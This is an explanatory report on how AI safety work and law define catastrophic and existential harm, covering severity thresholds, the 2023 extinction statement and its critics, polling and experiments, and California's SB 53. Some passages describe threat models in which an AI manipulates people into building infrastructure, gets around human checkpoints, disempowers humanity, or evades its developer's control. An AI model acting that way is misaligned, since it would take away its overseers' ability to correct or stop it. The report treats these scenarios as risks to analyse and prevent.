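# Extinction or Severe Harm: What AI Safety Work and Policy Should Aim to Prevent

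## What separates extinction, existential catastrophe and severe harm?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harms of very different sizes, and the people trying to prevent them have limited staff, money and political attention. Safety teams at AI companies must choose which dangers to test for, and legislatures must choose which harms a law should cover. Some researchers would put most of the effort into preventing human extinction, or a future in which people permanently lose the power to run their own affairs. Others would put it into preventing smaller disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped build, or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power stations.

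The choice of target matters because a measure that suits one can miss the other. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of studies on dangers from volcanoes to AI, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) argue for comparing dangers with one another because attention is scarce, mitigation costs money, and people who look at one danger at a time tend to fix on whichever has caught the public's imagination. They add that a precaution against one danger can create new hazards and raise the total risk. But comparing dangers requires a shared vocabulary, which this field does not quite have. "Catastrophic" may mean about 50 casualties in a statute and about 800 million deaths in a research report.

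### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people would not be extinction, because about 82 million would still be alive. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain more than how a disaster would start. People live in scattered places and in different circumstances, so the explanation must also cover why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The paper also distinguishes extinction from a state in which people are alive but can no longer have children. Getting from that state to extinction takes further assumptions about biology and technology.

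An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines the idea by classifying risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

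This scheme classifies disasters by whether humanity could recover, not by the number of deaths. Bostrom placed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years among the endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, still objects that the scheme consigns violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category and treats genocide as less than existential by definition. The objection is fair to the label, which sounds like a ranking of moral importance, but the definition only separates recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones. Whether the unrecoverable ones deserve priority is a moral question that needs its own argument.

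Later definitions also emphasized permanence. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside Bostrom's. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. That could mean human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilization, or what he called an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form.

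Why not simply use extinction as the definition? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it wrong in both directions. Extinction is bound to come at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe can lie only in its coming early. And if humans gave way to successors with similar intelligence and a similar capacity for well-being, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. On the other side, the definition leaves out cases that look about as bad:

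- a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilization
- a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently
- climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

Greaves therefore mainly uses premature extinction as a benchmark, counting any event about as bad or worse as an existential catastrophe. She concedes that this benchmark fails for people who do not think premature extinction would be enormously bad.

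The word "permanent" causes a second difficulty. Suppose a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI. People living under it could not know whether it would last forever or fall after sixty years, so they could not be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. One solution Greaves explores is to define the term by expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The takeover then counts if it sharply lowers the future's expected value, even if the regime later falls. Under either definition, calling something an existential catastrophe while people are still alive requires a forecast.

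After extinction, the outcome that comes up most often in discussions of AI is disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to steer its own future. This is a much larger claim than loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A company could lose control of a system one day and regain it the next. Sienicki and Sienicki list disempowerment separately from extinction and irreversible collapse because it could happen while people went on living and even prospering.

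### A ladder of sizes

A sub-existential catastrophe kills very many people or does very great damage, but humanity could still recover from it. The older term "global catastrophe" covers many of the same events, though people who use it have set different thresholds for what counts.

Bostrom and Cirkovic loosely defined a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped. They deliberately left the threshold between these vague. Baum's (2009) review of their book gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages "or more", which turned an example of a clear case into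 a minimum. The original definition could include a disaster with one million deaths.

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter definition, covering events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact", as quoted by ScienceAlert. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) likewise referred to the death of 10 percent of humanity or severe damage on a similar scale. A tenth of humanity is now about 820 million people, 82 times the earlier figure.

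The influenza pandemic of 1918 falls into that gap. It killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The same number of deaths today would be roughly 1 percent of humanity, which is a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition but, at least by death count, falls far short of the 2016 one. Grey and Segerie also set their threshold at a tenth of humanity, but they count people *affected* rather than killed. Their catastrophic class therefore includes mass unemployment and the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, which might cause no deaths.

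The table puts the main figures in order. It takes "thousands" as 5,000 so that the steps can be compared.

| Size of the disaster | Multiple of the previous size | Who draws a line there |
|---|---|---|
| 50 casualties | | some recent AI laws |
| Thousands of casualties | about 100 | at least one leading AI developer |
| 10 million deaths | about 2,000 | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| 820 million deaths | 82 | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues; Rhodes and colleagues |
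| 8.2 billion deaths | 10 | anyone whose target is extinction |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of about 164 million, but the steps between them are very uneven. Going from 50 casualties to 10 million deaths is a factor of 200,000, while going from a tenth of humanity to all of it is a factor of ten. Measured in deaths alone, extinction is therefore fairly close to the worst recoverable disasters. Any case for treating it as a separate category has to depend on losses other than the people alive at the time.

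A smaller disaster can also grow into extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, analyzed extinction risks by how a disaster starts to do damage, spreads worldwide and then reaches everyone. A different defence applies at each stage. If someone tried to start an outbreak with the help of AI, *prevention* would keep them from obtaining the pathogen, *response* would contain the disease before it spread around the world, and *resilience* would keep some people alive if containment failed. A smaller disaster can also do damage indirectly by acting as an existential risk factor, which is a condition or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one. A war that left governments unable to cooperate on AI might be an example.

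### Four uses of a severity line

Any of these figures can serve as a severity threshold, but a threshold that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

A research group can use a threshold of severity to state the goal of its work. A group that aims to reduce the probability of human extinction has chosen the highest threshold, but its daily work may still look modest, such as training a model to report its own mistakes.

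Researchers can also use a dividing line to choose which dangers to study. Bostrom and Cirkovic used their reference points to decide what their book would cover. A vague boundary causes few problems here because no one is penalized over a borderline case.

A threshold that triggers safeguards has to take effect before the harm occurs. Suppose a company's tests show that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen able to kill thousands. The company's policy is to hold back the model until it has better protection against misuse and theft. Nobody has died at this point, and "thousands" refers to possible deaths.

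Finally, crossing a line can trigger reporting or penalties. Suppose a law requires a developer to notify the authorities when its system has contributed to 50 deaths, and fines a developer that hides this. A court has to be able to apply the number, so the vagueness that was harmless in a book's introduction would be a serious defect in the law.

Mixing up these purposes leads to bad criticism of sensible rules. A legislature that writes 50 deaths into a reporting duty is choosing when it wants to be told about a problem. The threshold doesn't imply that 50 deaths matter as much as extinction, or that the legislature will ignore anything larger. A group that aims to prevent extinction likewise has no reason to wait for a danger of that size before it adds safeguards. A much lower trigger may work better because it gives the group time to act.

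### Harm, capability and risk thresholds

A severity line becomes a threshold once a rule attaches consequences to it. AI policy uses thresholds of several types, and the same danger can appear in each. Take the case of a biological attack, with invented numbers:

- A *harm threshold* is a stated number of deaths, injuries or dollars above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic. Example: an attack that kills more than 1,000 people is catastrophic.
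- A *capability threshold* is a described ability of an AI system that triggers stronger safeguards once the system has it. Example: the model can supply the steps that a person without laboratory training would need to make a known pathogen.
- A *risk threshold* is a maximum tolerated probability of a harm of a given size. Example: releasing the model must not raise the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than 0.01 percentage points.

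The harm threshold doesn't include a probability, so a company can't use it alone to decide whether to release a model. The capability threshold includes neither a probability nor a death count, although whoever chose which ability to worry about must have considered both. Testers usually look for uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over other available tools, such as textbooks and search engines. If the person could have done the same without the model, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answer looks dangerous.

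Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared the options for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at the time. They consider risk thresholds the more principled choice because these directly specify how much risk is too much. Other industries rely on them. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

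Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state its risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, which mark the capabilities that are too dangerous without extra safeguards. The company should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which testers can check more easily. Koessler and colleagues give a smaller role to compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The amount of computation is easy to measure and to forecast before training, but it is a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.

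Capability thresholds were also the most common type in companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper recommends that developers start with a small number of risk scenarios and word risk thresholds precisely enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

A risk threshold that limits only expected deaths per year can treat extinction the same as a smaller but likelier disaster. Expected deaths per year are the yearly probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people gives one expected death per year, and so does a one-in-8.2-billion yearly chance of extinction. Regulators who want to be stricter about larger disasters have to set several pairs of probability and severity. Koessler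 and colleagues observe that thresholds with several pairs seem to be much more common than those with one.

### Why disempowerment has no casualty figure

The ladder ranks outcomes by casualties, but disempowerment need not cause any. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how it might happen. People hand consequential decisions to AI systems, their own influence shrinks, they lose any realistic means of taking the decisions back, and the loss becomes permanent. Handing over decisions does not by itself disempower people, because they can still reverse it as long as they keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

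*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a cultural version of this scenario, speculative and extreme, in which no one has to die. AI systems come to produce culture faster than people can follow, increasingly for other AI systems, while manipulation overrides human judgment and turns people into passive consumers.

One possible alternative to counting deaths is measuring disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to measure it in individuals, using single transcripts of conversations with AI assistants. Its concept of "situational disempowerment" concerns whether a person sees the world accurately and judges and acts according to their own values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. A conversation with an assistant might push that person, without their noticing, towards the view that economic needs override environmental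 protection, or towards the opposite view. Losing a skill does not count unless it affects the person's perception, judgment or action.

Such a measure can show whether a product distorts people's decisions. Adding up distorted conversations does not measure the disempowerment of humanity, because their number is a poor guide to whether the harm is permanent. Society might recover from a million such conversations but be unable to reverse a single transfer of military command to AI systems. Measuring disempowerment in dollars does not work either, since the economy might grow while people lose control. Detecting it requires checking whether people can still overrule the systems, replace them and change the institutions that depend on them.

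## What did the 2023 extinction statement say, and why was it disputed?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

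The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed, and the German broadcaster DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that Yann LeCun, a Meta scientist who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, hadn't either. DW also criticized the one-sentence statement for not specifying what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do so.

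### Why the organizers named extinction

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organizers wrote that people were discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI" but found it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. They hoped a one-sentence statement would make this easier and create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. Common knowledge means that people who share a view also know that the others hold it. A researcher who worried about extinction but expected colleagues to laugh could now point to Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed.

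Dan Hendrycks, the organization's director, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). In the press release, he compared AI with pandemics, which the public had ignored before COVID-19, and argued that institutions should be in place before the danger arrives. He also cited cooperation against nuclear war as a precedent for the effort AI would need.

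The organizers were concerned about much more than extinction. A week later, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization also needed attention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted catastrophic dangers into four categories, including malicious use. In the press release, Hendrycks counted "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, so he must have meant something milder than humanity permanently losing the power to steer its future.

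### What did the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war mean?

Pandemics and nuclear wars can kill enormous numbers of people, but most would leave survivors who could rebuild. The statement therefore listed extinction alongside two dangers that are mostly not existential, without explaining how they were alike.

The research group Rethink Priorities noted in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that readers could understand the comparison in several ways. Some might take it to mean that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war. Others might think that AI belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it deserves a place in a general portfolio of risks. The organizers encouraged a strong reading with a press release headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The campaign group ControlAI later went further in *Extinction from AI*, describing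 the experts' warning as one of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war".

The statement contains no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who put it at 50 percent could both sign it in good faith. The signatures are good evidence that many experts thought the danger deserved serious work, but not of how likely they thought it was.

At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the statement's launch, that he had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a very low bar. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than to the comparison, and decided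 not to sign group statements again.

Another signatory, Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke of threats ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. The two men's remarks show that not every signatory expected extinction, though they don't show how many others read the sentence as Schneier did.

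### Is extinction too speculative to be urgent?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day of the launch. They accepted that some future AI system might wipe out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important.

Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believe existing systems or the next generation could kill everyone, the company leaders should shut down their data centers and the researchers should call for an end to such systems. If the signatories instead believe the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, then on their argument the signatories should give more weight to harms that are already here, such as growing inequality. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories held the second view.

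The second half of the dilemma holds only if a distant danger can wait, which depends on how long preparation takes. If reliable safeguards need ten years of work and the dangerous systems are twelve years away, the work has to start within two years. Hendrycks made the same point by comparison with COVID-19. This is a good argument for starting early on research and institutions that can make progress before the dangerous systems exist, but it is weak for safeguards that nobody could design without studying those systems. Lazar and colleagues also doubted that a society that neglects current AI harms would cope with future ones.

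They also objected to the phrase "risk from AI," which suggested to them an autonomous system that turns against people. Yet a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do the same damage earlier. This is a strong reason to guard against misuse, but the statement does not exclude misuse. Bengio's main scenario for how AI might come to threaten humanity was a malevolent person instructing a system to do harm, according to DW.

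*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes an "argument from human frailty", which holds that the remedy is to deal with human failings, as with other technologies. It replies that dealing with those failings might itself require understanding extreme scenarios, and that advanced AI may pose problems that earlier technologies did not.

A related objection compares the concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so if extinction is treated as an infinite loss, it outranks every other problem, however unlikely it is.

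They are right to reject that reasoning, but the case for preventing extinction does not require it. A 1 percent chance of losing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, a finite number that one can compare with the expected deaths from other dangers. The disagreement is then about how likely extinction is, and Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", though not impossible.

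### Would there be enough warning?

To explain that low estimate, Richards and colleagues write that species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing their environment. They then ask what an AI system would need in order to do each of these to humans.

To compete for resources, AI would have to stop depending on people for chips and electricity. That would require automating mines, power stations, chip factories, data centers and all the logistics between them. To hunt people, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. To change the climate, it would need a vast expansion of infrastructure, which people would have to build. Each of these steps, which they call checkpoints, would be visible and would give people a chance to intervene. Schneier took a similar view and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks,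 who expected merely annoying machines to appear long before belligerent ones.

The essay also discusses how an AI could get around the checkpoints by manipulating people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. To prevent this, the essay proposes countering the manipulation that exists today with public education and software similar to anti-phishing tools.

*Examining Popular Arguments* concludes that the checkpoints argument is not a compelling reason to give existential risk less priority. The argument is still useful because it gives specific things to watch for. Its weakness is the assumption that people who could intervene would do so. Someone has to notice the warning sign, have the authority to act on it, and be willing to accept any resulting loss. Automating a chip factory would look like a business success, and a company that declined to do it might lose to a rival.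 In 2023, the Center for AI Safety described AI development as a collective action problem, like overfishing, in which each party gains by going ahead even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

This affects how much protection several checkpoints give. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are four, and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous development. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. If the same commercial or military rivalry makes them all fail together, the chance is 20 percent, which is 125 times higher.

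AI's dependence on humans also protects people only while it lasts. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this by writing "for now". They think full automation is unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics develops more slowly than software. Someone who expects faster progress in robotics can accept their argument and still want safeguards soon. The natural response to the essay is to decide in advance which developments would trigger action and who would take it, for example by setting capability thresholds.

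### Does the warning serve the companies that signed it?

Lazar and colleagues suspected that AI company leaders who signed the statement would benefit from doing so. In their view, the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who use it to gather wealth and power, and these leaders were well placed to do this. Rules aimed at future rogue systems could strengthen their position further. DW noted that Altman, who often called for regulation, had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's draft AI rules before partly withdrawing the threat.

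A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but doesn't make it false. Many academics also signed the statement, and the leaders of Meta, which has large AI interests of its own, did not. Some sceptics have commercial ties too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the *Noema* essay's four authors, was a vice president at Google. The essay accepts that most researchers who raise the alarm are probably sincere.

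The charge is stronger against particular policies than against the statement, which proposed none. Richards and colleagues gave the example of limiting the open release of AI models, which might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread but could also hamper efforts to prevent monopolies. A small developer might be unable to meet a requirement that a large one could easily afford. On the other hand, the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, backed a proposal that would cost the companies money. The proposal came from the AI Now Institute, which works on the present harms of AI, and would make developers legally liable for harm caused by their systems.

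### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The most common complaint in 2023 was that the debate about extinction would draw attention away from other issues. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks, and called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

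Richards and colleagues went further than most and described how the distraction would work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people pay attention to what others pay attention to. A regulator who designs rules for superintelligence may therefore neglect biased software or surveillance. Richards and colleagues also claimed that a focus on existential risk could impair work on known harms, but not the other way around.

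The organizers replied that many dangers have shared solutions. Liability would cover copyright infringement as well as chemical weapons. Another proposal from the AI Now Institute, that people should be able to override an AI system's decisions, would help against both biased decisions and systems with harmful goals. But shared solutions do not settle what happens when a legislature has time for only one of two bills. In January 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments* found that the distraction claim still lacked empirical support.

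**The experiments.** Three months later Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published the most direct test so far. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruited through the survey platform Prolific:

- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.
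- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

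Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should rate those harms lower.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would reach the usual 5 percent significance level by chance even if no headline had any effect, so the last column shows p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

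| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
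| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. In Study 1 they also raised concern about immediate harms rather than distracting from them. The only result suggesting distraction came from Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce this drop. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from its figures runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

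Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if existential harms include the end of humanity. This result suggests that many people do not think about severity in the way this debate assumes.

Some supporters have overstated what the study shows. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

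Her caution is justified, because the experiments tested only part of the claim. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. The ratings in the table also let participants become more concerned about everything at once, but a committee with ten days of hearings cannot give everything more time. The participants were members of the public, so the results do not show how legislators, regulators or editors respond. Researchers could test the claim more closely by giving legislative staff a fixed number of hearings to allocate and seeing whether a briefing on extinction changes the allocation.

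Government actions in 2023 provide some evidence on whether the statement drew attention away from AI's present harms, as critics said. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, five months after the statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers had said beforehand that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

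Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but gave no timetable.

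Google searches show no general displacement of interest in other AI topics by interest in existential risk. After adjustment for overall interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other topics, the association was close to zero.

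This is weak evidence about cause and effect. ChatGPT raised interest in every aspect of AI after its release in November 2022, so attention and money for present harms might have grown even faster without the extinction debate. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so funding in 2023 may not yet have reflected the debate. The figures make it hard to argue that the debate caused attention to present harms to collapse during 2023, but they don't rule out a smaller or later loss.

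### What did the public think of the sentence?

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about the statement and weighted their answers to match the population. It estimated that 59 percent agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. In a second poll, 70 percent of voters agreed, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, warns that several organizations behind such polls, including Rethink Priorities, may have agendas.

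People could agree with the sentence without being afraid. In the same June poll, 68 percent worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the effects of AI in their daily lives. Answers about extinction itself depended heavily on how the question was asked. When an earlier survey offered verbal categories, about 66 percent chose "not at all likely". When the June poll asked for a percentage chance by the year 2100, the average answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. A journalist could use these figures to report that most Americans dismiss the danger or that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, but neither report would be a good guide to what people believe.

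Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 new participants and studied the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed. A single answer could contain several reasons:

- 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, and often named climate change.
- 23.4 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6 percent thought AI was not yet a threat.
- 8.8 percent believed that people would keep AI under control.

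In the largest group of answers, many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. They might still support rules against AI dangers, just as someone who agreed with the statement might oppose a particular law. The polls are therefore better evidence of how people react to one piece of wording than of demand for any policy. As Rethink Priorities acknowledged, people may also have thought of their stated reasons afterwards.

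### From the 2023 sentence to the superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, released a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably", as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement had more than 700 signatories at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000.

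The Center for AI Safety described the new statement as building on earlier letters, including its own, but the new text does not mention extinction. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), puts extinction last in a list of harms that begins with economic displacement and includes the loss of civil liberties and threats to national security. People who disagree about extinction can sign such a text for other reasons. The supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

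The superintelligence statement also partly answers a challenge from 2023, when Lazar and colleagues and Richards and colleagues asked why people who feared extinction did not demand a halt. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed the 2023 extinction statement, now called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, though not of AI in general. Russell described this as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers saw a significant chance of extinction. The prominent supporters named in the announcement do not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

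At the same time, the institute published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent did not want a race to build it. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5 percent who supported unregulated development from 100, which would count undecided respondents as opponents of the race.

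*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes two 2025 publications that made bolder claims than the 2023 statement: the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On El Louadi's reading, both assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He separately examines the steps they rely on, which are an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly improves itself, the superintelligence that results, and a lethal conflict between its goals and human ones. Doubt about any of these steps seriously weakens a claim of near-certainty, but it matters much less to the 2023 statement, which someone who thought extinction improbable could still endorse.

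Some people who want stronger AI rules have come to doubt that extinction is the right message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centered on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilization. They think this is because people tend to avoid thinking about death, exponential growth is hard to grasp, and the messages had no link to people's own lives. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi had likewise found in their experiments that people worried more about immediate harms, so organizers who want broad support have reason to start with those harms, even if they consider extinction the greater danger.

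## How do laws define a catastrophic harm from AI?

California enacted the first American law on the safety of frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and lawmakers elsewhere have since borrowed its definition of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

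SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. The law doesn't forbid companies to build dangerous models or give any official the power to stop one. The company chooses the plan's capability thresholds, but the legal definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the plan must cover.

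### The parts of California's definition

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet several conditions at once. It must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to a large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

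- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

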